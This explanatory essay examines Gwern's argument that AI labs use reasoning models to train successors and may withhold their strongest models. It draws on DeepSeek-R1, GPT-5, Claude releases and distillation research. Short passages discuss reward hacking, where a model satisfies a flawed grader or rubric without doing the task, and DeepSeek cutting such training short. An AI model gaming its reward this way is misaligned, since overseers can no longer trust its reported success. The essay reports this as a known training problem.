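# Gwern's Argument That AI Labs Keep Their Best Reasoning Models Internal to Train Successors

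## What Gwern's comment says

Gwern Branwen is the pen name of a researcher and writer whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits as one of the first people to foresee the scaling of language models. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, Gwern argued that neural networks keep gaining abilities as they are given more data and computing power. In January 2025 he posted a comment about reasoning models, a newer kind of system, on LessWrong, a public forum used by many people who work on AI safety. He argued that much of a reasoning model's value lies in the training data it produces for its successor, so a company might do better to keep its strongest model to itself. Readers drew from this a rule of thumb for forecasting, that the leading AI companies, or labs, already have more capable models than the ones the public can use.

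The comment was online by 16 January, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted its opening on his blog. Gwern kept adding to it over the following days, and some of the additions are denials.

### o1, o3 and the post that Gwern answered

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released it in full that December. It is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. One complete attempt is a rollout, and its written record is a transcript. Many outsiders thought o1 was GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard chat model at the time, with this extra training, though Irpan (2024) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

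Much of the excitement came from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) reproduces them in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. One plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, against the computing power used to train it to reason. The other plots accuracy against test-time compute, the computing power that a model uses while it answers, on longer reasoning or on many attempts. Gwern also calls this search. Accuracy rises in both charts, but the axes for computing power are logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the one before. *Beware of the new scaling paradigm* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, looking forward to versions that would think for hours, days or even weeks.

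By mid-January, OpenAI was also selling subscribers on its most expensive plan access to o1-pro, which uses more test-time compute than o1. It had announced a successor, o3, but had not yet released it.

In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Ryan Kidd (2025) concluded that frontier models would probably cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that each take expert mathematicians hours, and 88% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, where the average paid online worker scores 75%. But at its highest setting it used about $3,000 of computing on a single ARC-AGI task. Kidd found some comfort in the higher cost. A well-known takeover scenario by the writer Holden Karnofsky assumes that whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it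 for about a year, which nobody could afford at thousands of dollars a task.

### The argument

Gwern replied that Kidd had left out something major. Kidd's calculation treats test-time compute as a running cost that a lab pays each time a customer asks a question, but Gwern argues that it can also be an investment.

When o1 solves a hard problem after several dead ends, a customer gets only the answer, but the lab can keep the transcript, cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model then reaches the answer more directly. Gwern says without qualification that every problem o1 solves is a training example for o3, although he cites no OpenAI document showing that the company does this. He calls repeated rounds of this process bootstrapping, because a model's best rollouts train a better model, which then produces better rollouts. The edited comment lists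 the rounds as he imagined them, from GPT-4o through o1-preview and o1-pro to o3.

Gwern explains why such transcripts are so valuable with a point Brown liked to make, that even a fairly short search can raise a model's performance to that of a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. If that is right, a lab can have today's model write, slowly and at great expense, the sort of solutions that a far larger model would write at once, and then train on them. Gwern compares this to getting data from an advanced model from the future.

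Search has a limit, though, and the case for bootstrapping depends on it. Drawing on a 2021 study of board-game programs by Andy Jones, Gwern compares search to a stimulant because scores jump at first and then flatten. He uses chess as an example. Even early computers could examine more positions per second than a grandmaster, and if quantity were enough, they would have solved the game in the 1960s. The hard part is examining the right positions. A lab that keeps buying more attempts from the same model soon pays a lot for very little improvement, and the money is better spent on training a smarter model that searches better, using transcripts the lab already has.

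Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on 20 December that it would be "really strange" to be able to buy marginally more performance for exponentially more money. Gwern asked who would pay for that. Few users need a slightly better answer at a hugely higher price. The lab might, because it can train its next model on the better answers, which then contribute to every answer that model gives.

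Gwern then uses Kidd's figure to argue against deployment, writing that if a model costs 1,000 times more to serve than people expected, "that is a reason to not deploy at all". A lab could instead spend the same computing power on further training, feed the results of search back into the model, and soon have a better model that costs only 100 times more than expected, then 10 times more, then no more than expected, then less. He calls this distilling, which usually means training one model on the outputs of another to make a cheaper model that is nearly as good. He uses the word in that sense and also for the step in which a model learns to reach, without search, answers that it or its predecessor could previously reach only by searching.

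Kidd also expected costs to fall, by about ten times a year, and at that rate a thousandfold premium would disappear in three years. But in Gwern's account, much of the fall happens inside the lab, before customers see anything. Gwern does not say how this affects Kidd's conclusion about safety, but it fairly clearly implies that high running costs would keep a lab from running many AI copies only until it had trained a cheaper model.

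Gwern expected little of this to be visible from outside. The data centres might spend nearly all their time on rollouts, since the training that follows takes little compute by comparison, but outsiders would, as before, see chips and electricity go in and a smarter model come out three to six months later. He wrote that they "may never see the intermediate models".

### The comparison with AlphaZero

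Gwern's argument draws on AlphaZero, the program that Google's DeepMind used to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in 2017. AlphaZero's neural network proposes promising moves for a given position. A search then explores where those moves lead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training makes the network more likely to propose the move the search chose, so the next search starts from better suggestions. This cycle repeats over millions of games that the program plays against itself.

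Gwern writes that the finished AlphaZero network plays at around the level of a human professional with no search at all, and that a search only a few moves deep makes it superhuman. The final version was the strongest and also needed little compute to run, because the compute-heavy search had happened during training. He expected reasoning models to develop the same way. He compares the "intermediate models" that outsiders may never see to snapshots of AlphaZero from a third of the way through training, which Go players never saw either.

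Vladimir Nesov had already used the same AlphaZero analogy in the title of a 2024 LessWrong post, *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*. The post suggested that model-written data might at some point make human data mostly unnecessary in the later stages of training.

The analogy to AlphaZero is weaker in two places. The rules of Go determine who won, but most tasks that people give a language model have no verifier that reliably decides whether an answer is right, as Gwern conceded in a later reply in the thread. AlphaZero's history is also a guide to how the cost of a capability can fall during training, but DeepMind had no paying customers waiting for the snapshots, so it never had to weigh another month of training against a month of sales.

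### Three claims

The comment runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The training-data claim is that reasoning models are valuable mainly because their solutions train the next model, though Gwern says only that this is "much of the point". A month later, Ord also distinguished between labs using extra thinking in their own training and using it for customers, and judged the effects of the first harder to predict. It might only revive the older kind of scaling, in which labs train bigger models on more data, or it might be a form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to make a better one.

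The withholding claim is that labs therefore have reason to keep their strongest models private. This follows only if computing power is scarce, because a lab with enough chips can both sell a model and train on its transcripts. The training-data claim gives a lab reason to hold a model back only if the chips serving customers could be producing rollouts instead, and if those rollouts are worth more to the lab than the customers' money and whatever it learns from their use. Gwern dealt with part of this in an edit. He thought releasing o1-pro would bring OpenAI little training data, because the company does not train on business users' sessions unless they opt in, and he assumed most of the customers would be business users. He could not establish whether OpenAI trained on o1-pro sessions at all. He also gave a commercial reason for withholding. The Chinese lab DeepSeek was selling its reasoning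 model r1 for about a twentieth of the price of o1, which he took to show how much room there was to ship a small, cheap model and keep the big one.

The third claim is a guess about why OpenAI staff had begun to sound, in Gwern's view, almost euphoric on Twitter. He suggested that watching the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 "may be why". They may have felt that they had crossed a threshold, after which o4 or o5 could automate AI research and do the remaining work. He compared two of Altman's statements. In November 2024 Altman said he could see a path along which progress kept compounding, and by early January he said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly a system that can do most of what people can do.

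This last passage caused most of the confusion. Gwern wrote it largely from the point of view of the people he was describing, including a jibe about letting DeepSeek chase OpenAI's tail lights. This makes it hard to separate his account of their confidence from his own opinion, and many readers did not try. Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer who followed the episode, complained that people sharing the comment had turned Gwern's suggestion that OpenAI's staff might feel close to superintelligence into a claim that they were close. Ruthenis also doubted that the excitable accounts belonged to OpenAI employees, and advised readers to discard whatever they had concluded from supposed leaks. But he called what Gwern had written about the potential of o1 and its successors plausible and compelling.

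### Hedges, edits and the popular version

An early copy of the thread preserves the comment before most of the edits. The withholding claim is already there in mild form. Gwern is "mildly surprised" that OpenAI has bothered to release o1-pro when it could have put the computing power into training o3. The early copy also has the line about intermediate models, qualified by "may", and the advice not to deploy, which holds only "to the extent that" serving costs really are a thousand times higher. It includes no statement of how much of OpenAI's supposed confidence Gwern shared.

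After what he called the "absurd response" to the comment, Gwern clarified that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. He thought the training method behind o1 might turn out to be "one weird trick" that lifts benchmark scores once, startles everyone and then gives way to the ordinary pace of progress. He would first want to see real far transfer, in which skill gained on mathematics and code carries over to quite different tasks. "I am trying to figure out what they think", he wrote. In a later reply he said that it did not look like a breakout to him, and he wondered whether OpenAI was wrong or knew something he did not. He also named people whose optimism he had in mind, including Altman, Brown and the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, and explicitly excluded several of the anonymous accounts.

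Anyone who read the comment in its first days therefore read a bolder version than the current one. But not all of the additions made it more cautious. The edits also added Brown's point about much larger models, the price comparison with DeepSeek, and a guess that Google had a large reasoning model it was not talking about.

The popular claim that labs hide their best models has some basis in Gwern's comment. He gives a reason why a lab might do so and offers two hedged examples: Anthropic had "apparently" kept a large Claude model private to train a smaller one, and Google "probably" had an undisclosed model. But his evidence about OpenAI, the company he was mainly discussing, suggested the opposite, because OpenAI was selling o1-pro, which surprised him. Readers inferred the general rule that labs do keep their best models private.

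Gwern's comment gives less support to the belief that public releases understate the frontier. He comes closest to stating it at the end of a footnote on Anthropic, also added late, where he says that public numbers are always "long outdated and incomplete". His main argument concerns stages on the way to a finished model, and it ends with the public getting something better than the model it never saw, at a lower price. That describes a delay rather than a lasting gap between what labs have and what they sell.

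The idea of a widening gap between internal and released models has other sources, including The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, a newsletter article by Alberto Romero, also from January 2025, that does not mention Gwern. Romero proposed that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was keeping it internal because it was more useful for teaching other models than as a product. On this view, the labs' internal models would pull further ahead of anything they released, and GPT-5 might never come out. He labelled the theory "pure speculation", but in a later article on GPT-5 he maintained that he had been right, apart from a detail about the teacher model. Gwern's comment does not describe an ever-widening lead or estimate the size of the gap, in months or in capability, so a forecaster who wants to correct for hidden models needs an estimate from another source.

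## Whether reasoning models train their successors

The claim that reasoning models generate training data for their successors is plausible only if a lab can get enough correct solutions for the computing power it uses and can tell them from wrong ones.

### The loop

A lab has its current model attempt each problem in a set many times. It discards the failed attempts using a verifier, such as a known solution or a test that a program must pass. The lab then cleans up the remaining transcripts and trains a model on them. If the new model solves more of the problems, the lab repeats the process with harder ones.

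Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries. No customer would want it for that job, but a lab with 10,000 such problems can run 1,000 tries at each. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here that is about 63%, so 10 million tries give the lab a correct transcript for about 6,300 of the problems. If training on those transcripts raises the success rate on similar problems to one in 100, the lab can solve about as many with a tenth of the tries. It can then use the remaining tries on problems that were too hard for the old model.

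This arithmetic assumes a perfect verifier. If the verifier instead wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 failed attempts, the first round yields about 10,000 bad transcripts and about 10,000 good ones, so half the training data is wrong. In the second round, when the model succeeds once in 100 tries, bad transcripts make up only about 9% of the data. A slightly unreliable verifier therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, which are the ones the lab most wants to learn from.

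### Trading search for training

Gwern's confidence that training could replace search came largely from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He saved snapshots of the networks during training and had some of them play with different amounts of search, from 1 position to 512. More search could make a snapshot much stronger, but the gains then levelled off. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player reach the same strength with about 15 times less test-time compute, until there was no search left to remove.

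That trade is why Gwern expected a better-trained model to need little compute to run. Jones was surprised by it because he had assumed that the same improvement would take much less compute at test time than in training. He suggested that search has to improve only the current decision, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

His figure also gives a way to estimate the training compute needed for a step that Gwern passes over quickly, which is reducing a model's serving cost from 1,000 times that of contemporary models to no more than theirs. At the Hex rate, cutting search by a factor of 1,000 would take about 350 times as much training compute. A lab might manage that if its first training run was small, but it would need a very large number of queries to recover the cost. There is no particular reason to expect the same rate in language models.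 *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar growth in strength with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but cites only Jones for the trade between training and search.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on how it built its reasoning model, provides some evidence that search levels off in language models too. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt.

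### Who supplies the answers

In Hex and Go, the rules provide feedback by determining who wins. A commenter in Gwern's thread asked where a language model's feedback would come from. A computer can test a program by running it, and a proof checker such as Lean can check a formal proof, but neither can grade a book summary or a proof written in ordinary English. The commenter argued that if another model does the grading, training cannot take the student much beyond the grader's knowledge. Someone also has to write the problems and answers. The commenter suspected that o1 and o3 relied heavily on expert annotation, in which case the annotators' ability would limit what the models could learn. If the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, was 1,000 times harder than anything people could annotate, the commenter argued, this kind of training would never solve it.

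Gwern's reply dealt mainly with a related complaint, that o1 and o3 often reached right answers by bad reasoning. He argued that correct transcripts are so rare at first that a lab cannot be selective. If one rollout in 1,000 reaches the right answer, also requiring a valid formal proof would leave the lab with nothing to train on. The lab should let the model solve problems in any way it can, and later return to the easiest ones with stricter criteria. It might then require shorter transcripts, or have a second model delete the digressions. This order is sensible, but as the commenter pointed out, it does not explain who supplies the answers.

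In a later reply, Gwern conceded most of the objection. He did not expect great skill at coding to make a model exceptionally good at booking plane tickets, and he expected o1-style training to plateau because it lacks reliable verifiers. A language model can learn to satisfy a flawed grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, whereas AlphaZero cannot cheat the rules of Go. He noted that even in mathematics, a proof checker can guarantee that a theorem is true but not that it is worth caring about. He still thought that mastering mathematics and coding alone would be "massive for AI progress".

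### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek published its recipe later in January 2025 and has since added detail. It first trained a model called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, which were scored mostly on whether the final answer was right. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. Over about five million attempts, its score on the AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

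R1-Zero's transcripts were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek had human annotators and its ordinary chat model rewrite several thousand correct ones in a more natural style. It trained a second model on the rewritten transcripts and then applied reinforcement learning. This intermediate model answered a large set of problems several times each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct transcripts, about 600,000 in all. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation, trained a model on the combined set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

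In this pipeline, DeepSeek twice trains one model on selected rollouts from another. The second round produced a small gain. The intermediate model scored 74.0% on the AIME, and the model trained on its transcripts scored 78.1% before any further reinforcement learning. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 63.5% to 64.6%. The other 200,000 training samples may account for some of this gain. There were also more correct answers to collect, because R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, about ten points more than with a single attempt.

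DeepSeek saw a larger effect when it used the same 800,000 samples to train smaller models. It tried two methods on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of direct reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after training on the samples alone. On LiveCodeBench the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. This is good evidence for Gwern's point about cost, since a small model learned more from a strong model's transcripts than from its own trial and error. It is much weaker evidence that each generation can surpass the last, because the small model remained below R1. DeepSeek thought that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

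The recipe also supports the commenter's doubts. Mathematics and code make up about 97% of the reasoning transcripts. Many of the problems came from exams and competitions, and DeepSeek left proofs out of its reinforcement learning because their correctness is hard to determine. It used another model to score general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training of this kind could lead to reward hacking.

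DeepSeek also tried a closer imitation of AlphaZero, searching through partial answers guided by a second network that estimated how promising each one was. It could not get this to improve the model round after round, because text branches into far more possibilities than a chess position does and the second network was hard to train. DeepSeek succeeded with a cruder method, in which the model wrote complete attempts and DeepSeek kept the good ones.

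### Cleaned transcripts

Gwern imagined a lab cutting the dead ends out of a transcript before training on it. That might remove the most useful part, since a student model trained only on direct solutions gets no examples of how to notice a mistake and back out of it. DeepSeek similarly complains that solutions written by people often omit reflection and checking. In a reply in the thread, Gwern gave a related warning about agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as one that jitters while it waits for a ball to bounce back. If training penalises the wasted movement too early, the agent may stop exploring and end up doing nothing.

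After training on the rewritten R1-Zero transcripts, DeepSeek's second model scored 59.0% on the AIME and 58.0% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 77.9% and 88.1% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to the small number of transcripts, which is reasonable, since the second model learned from a few thousand examples and R1-Zero from five million rollouts. Later training raised the AIME score above R1-Zero's, but the finished model, R1, still scored about nine points lower than R1-Zero on the olympiad.

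DeepSeek wanted the rewritten transcripts to keep their reflection and checking, so this did not test the removal of dead ends. For the larger set, DeepSeek discarded messy transcripts instead of editing them, and a published example from that set still includes the line "Wait, that seems too simplified." A proper test would train two student models on the same solutions, with the dead ends left in for one model and removed for the other.

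### From o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI gave its clearest confirmation of the training-data claim when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sébastien Bubeck, listed as a presenter in *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a notice on the company's forum, said OpenAI had used o3 to craft a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics in a way the raw web could not. According to the machine transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, he added that this interaction between generations of models "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". He gave no figures for how much of GPT-5's training data came from o3 or how much it helped. OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), does not mention the curriculum.

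A curriculum may also differ from the training data Gwern described. He meant hard problems that a model had solved by search, while Bubeck's comparison with the web suggests explanatory material, which o3 could have written without solving anything new. The two kinds of data could overlap in programming. Forward Future's *Inside GPT-5*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes OpenAI as turning to model-generated data, especially in areas such as coding.

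GPT-5 behaved as Gwern would have predicted in one respect. In OpenAI's own tests, it outperformed o3 while writing 50 to 80% less, as you would expect of a model that had learned to reach its predecessor's answers more directly. Other improvements in training could have had the same effect.

OpenAI was selling public access to o3 when GPT-5 appeared and replaced it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's use of o3 to teach GPT-5 therefore supports Gwern's claim that labs use reasoning models to produce training data for their successors, but it does not support his claim that they withhold their best models from the public.

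### Specialist teachers

Several technical reports from 2026 describe a different way for one model to train another, called on-policy distillation. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher supplies a probability for each token, or fragment of a word, the student might write next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference is the reverse KL divergence, which is the average, over text the student writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability for each token to the teacher's. It is large where the student gives high probability to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Because the student receives guidance throughout its own attempts, including failed ones, the method avoids much of the worry about cleaned transcripts.

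The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and merging them into one student. On tests of mathematics and coding, the student equalled or beat the best specialist in most domains. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven. Both teams left the verifier's rewards out of the merging stage. The Solar team reasoned that each specialist had already learned from them during its own training.

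A teacher model can pass on skills that no verifier can check. For example, one of the two teachers in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) specialised in helpfulness, safety and conversation. But someone still has to train the teacher in those skills, so the commenter's problem remains. The student also has to be able to follow the teacher, and according to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a teacher's guidance is harder to use where the two models favour different tokens at the same point.

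All of these teachers are specialists that a developer trained for merging, and none is an earlier generation of the student. Their use shows that training models on other models' judgements has become an ordinary technique, but it provides little evidence about whether each generation can improve the next.

### The predicted plateau

In mathematics there was no sign of a plateau by December 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, the commenter's example of a problem that this kind of training might never reach, fell to a proof found with AI in November. In the same month OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major open problem in optimisation about how many edges it takes to travel between the corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof passed Lean, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

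Proof checkers considerably weaken the objection about annotators, because they can check a proof without an answer key, so people only have to state the theorem. But the new proofs do not show how much the models benefited from their predecessors' transcripts. They also settle questions that people had already judged important, so they do not resolve Gwern's doubt about whether a model can recognise a theorem worth proving.

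His prediction looks better outside mathematics and code. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), who expect AI to keep improving quickly, describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning skill transferred poorly. But AI can still improve at open-ended work while the gap widens. On OpenAI's internal test of work from more than 40 occupations, including law and sales, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in about half of cases and did better than o3.

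Gains like these need not come from transfer, either. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI staff said they had collected users' frustrations with its models in coding tools and turned them into a rubric, a written set of criteria, which they used to shape how GPT-5 communicates and collaborates. A rubric is a much weaker verifier than the rules of Go, and a model can probably learn to game it. But a lab can use one to train directly on work that has no single right answer, so better results in law or sales do not show that skill in mathematics has carried over.

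## Whether labs withhold their best models, and why

A lab can train on a model's output and also sell the model, as OpenAI did with o3. Gwern's main example of a model that a lab chose not to sell was Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced in 2024 and never released.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic's models came in three sizes, from smallest to largest: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In June 2024 the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and promised 3.5 Opus later that year. In October it released 3.5 Haiku and an improved Sonnet, still numbered 3.5, and the promise of 3.5 Opus disappeared from its website.

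Bloomberg offered an explanation in November, in an article that NDTV republished. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by less than its size and running costs warranted. A spokesperson said the company had changed its website for marketing reasons, to show only available models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he still planned to release the model but would not give a date.

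A month later, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Laws* that 3.5 Opus had performed well, rejecting the idea that it had disappointed. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, they said Anthropic had kept the model private to improve the smaller Sonnet. According to them, Opus wrote training data for Sonnet and scored Sonnet's answers during training. They wrote that the resulting October Sonnet performed much better than the June version at about the same running cost. They named no source for this account, which Gwern repeated.

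Amodei seemed to contradict the SemiAnalysis account in January 2025, when he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no "larger or more expensive model" had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* treats this as a denial of the Opus story. But Amodei also wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly the first four months of 2024, and released 15 months after GPT-4. Both dates fit the June version of Sonnet, not the October version SemiAnalysis was writing about, so he and SemiAnalysis could both be right. Still, the rumour he was answering was presumably about the October version, and most readers would have taken "3.5 Sonnet" to include the model then on sale. His denial therefore makes the SemiAnalysis account less likely but doesn't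 rule it out.

The Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis accounts are easier to reconcile, since a model can disappoint as a product and still be useful for training other models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a newsletter article from December 2024, points out that in both accounts Anthropic trained the model and then decided not to release it. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus and $15 for 3.5 Sonnet, so a new Opus would have had to justify a price perhaps five times Sonnet's. The newsletter argues that if the new model had been dramatically better, Anthropic would have released it and charged accordingly, as OpenAI had just done with o1-pro.

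This is probably the best reading of the episode, and it makes 3.5 Opus a poor example of a lab hiding a breakthrough. The model better illustrates Gwern's narrower point about the cost of shipping big models, but even that applied only for a time, since Anthropic went back to selling Opus models and had reached Opus 4.8 by June 2026.

### The large Gemini

Gwern's other example was an undisclosed Google model whose existence he inferred. On 21 January 2025, Google was promoting a new reasoning model in its Flash series, which he judged to be small from its speed and price. Google's announcements did not say whether it had trained this model from scratch or distilled it from a bigger one, and Gwern guessed that it was distilled.

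Google had not released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. But Bloomberg had reported that an upcoming Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations, so Google may not have had a larger model good enough to sell. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from the larger series that Gwern had in mind. If an early version of that model already existed in January, the public waited about two months for it. We can't tell from the release whether Google had used it to train the smaller model.

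### What a lab gives up

One reason to release a strong model is that sales help pay for training. Patel and colleagues describe labs as spreading the cost of training over both their own internal work and a large, growing number of users. A lab that sells nothing has to raise the whole sum from investors, who are easier to convince when they can see people using the product. Waiting is also risky if competitors are close behind. In January 2025, Amodei thought several companies could, for the time being, produce good reasoning models. A lab that holds one back in those conditions may lose customers to its rivals.

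One commenter in Gwern's thread pointed out that users are also a source of training material. People who use a model for real work bring new problems and show which answers solved them.

Gwern replied to some of this. His point about OpenAI's business users, whose sessions are mostly excluded from training, also applies to Anthropic's strongest models. In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic (2026) requires business traffic to be kept for 30 days for safety purposes but promises not to train on it. Gwern also wrote that a lab can hire experts if it wants hard questions or thorough testing. This reply is less convincing because, although experts are good at writing difficult problems, a large and varied public will find failures that nobody at the lab thought to look for.

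The withholding claim also depends on chips being scarce. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which found that labs would probably spend similar amounts of computing power on training models and on running them. In a simple model, a lab can keep performance the same by using ten times more compute in training and ten times less at run time, or the reverse. The product of the two amounts is then fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. But running a model includes producing rollouts to train the next one, so we can't infer from an even split how much compute is left for customers.

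The revenue a lab forgoes by producing rollouts depends heavily on the task. In the earlier example of 10 million attempts at a set of problems, attempts of 10,000 tokens each would total 100 billion tokens. At $50 per million, Anthropic's June 2026 price for output from its best public model, those tokens would sell for $5 million. A frontier lab can afford that and still serve customers. If the attempts are long pieces of agent work at a million tokens each, the same number of attempts would produce tokens worth $500 million at that price, and the lab might have to choose between producing rollouts and serving customers.

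Anthropic faced a shortage of this kind when it launched that model, Claude Fable 5. It expected more demand than it could reliably meet, so it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it until it had enough capacity. Anthropic released the model and rationed it by price, although Gwern's argument suggests that a lab short of chips would have been tempted to keep it for itself.

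### Copying by rivals

Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's outputs. Patel and colleagues say Chinese labs and open-source developers caught up with GPT-4 quickly in large part because they trained on its outputs. This gives even a lab with plenty of chips a reason to withhold a model.

Labs have found ways to sell a model and still make it harder to copy. OpenAI showed o1's users the final answer but not the full chain of thought, which kept rivals from getting the transcripts that Gwern considered valuable. With Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier, a separate AI system that looks for signs of large-scale copying and diverts suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Neither measure fully prevents copying, since answers alone are useful training data and a careful copier can try to look like an ordinary customer.

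Gwern returns to the same problem in a later essay, *LLM Daydreaming*. He proposes that a model spend its idle time "daydreaming" by picking two unrelated facts, looking for an interesting connection between them, and passing the result to a critic model that keeps the few good ideas. Almost every pair would be useless, so he guesses that the process might multiply costs by about 20, more than most users would pay. A lab could pay that much to create training data for the next generation of small, cheap models. Rivals could not easily copy the results by questioning those models, because they would not know what to ask.

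The essay keeps the economic argument of the 2025 comment but depends less on labs keeping their models secret. Most customers get the small models, and the most expensive tiers go to valuable uses such as research and development. The lab keeps the data private. Gwern presents no experiment, so this is a proposal about what labs might do, not evidence of what they have done.

### How long releases have taken

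The table shows the main cases in which a lab has acknowledged a model before a general release or without a general release. Claude Mythos Preview is the only model with a published date for the start of internal use, so most of the other lags are minimums.

| Model | First dated sign of it | General release | Lag | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Announced December 2024 | April 2025 | At least 4 months | Safety testing |
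| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announced July 2025 | None planned for "many months" | Several months or more | Experimental; needed polish |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | Successor, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks | Misuse in cyberattacks; cost, in leaked drafts |
| GPT-5.6 | Shown to US government by late May 2026 | 9 July 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Government request |
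| Claude research model | Mathematical result published 10 August 2026 | None announced | Open | None |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Disclosed 14 August 2026 | None planned | Open | Exploratory model |

When OpenAI announced o3, it invited outside researchers to test its safety. Safety testing does not account for the whole delay in releasing the model, because in February Altman planned to fold o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately, and he changed his mind only in April.

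The olympiad model is a clearer case of a lab selling something weaker than it had. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In the announcement, which Willison reproduces, OpenAI said that GPT-5 was coming soon but that it would not release anything with the same mathematical ability for several months. OpenAI therefore told customers in advance that its new flagship would be weaker than an internal model, at least in mathematics. Jerry Tworek, a researcher there, later explained that public releases have to meet high standards of polish, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. The model was still in development at that point. Customers did have access to a related system. The Decoder reported at the time that, according to Tworek,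 ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched the same week as the olympiad announcement, ran on an earlier version of the same reinforcement learning system.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Claude Mythos Preview comes closest to the sequence Gwern described. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and on 7 April the company gave access to a limited group of partners that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release "largely" for that reason, and said its safety policy had not required the decision.

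Anthropic also held the model back because it was "very expensive for us to serve" and the company wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release, according to drafts that leaked before the launch and were reported by The Decoder. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. It sold the same underlying model to approved partners as Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Mythos 5 was as good as Mythos Preview or somewhat better in most cases.

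A lab limited access to an expensive model and within a few months sold one at least as good for much less, roughly as Gwern had predicted. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had learned partly from data written by other models, but it did not say that Mythos Preview had produced training data for Fable 5, so that part of the prediction is unconfirmed. Anthropic attributed the delay to the time needed to build safeguards, and its actions fit that explanation well. It gave the model first to people who defend software, and when it released Fable 5 it blocked most of the uses it had been worried about. Mythos Preview was also not a hidden intermediate model, since Anthropic published a long report on it and let partners use it.

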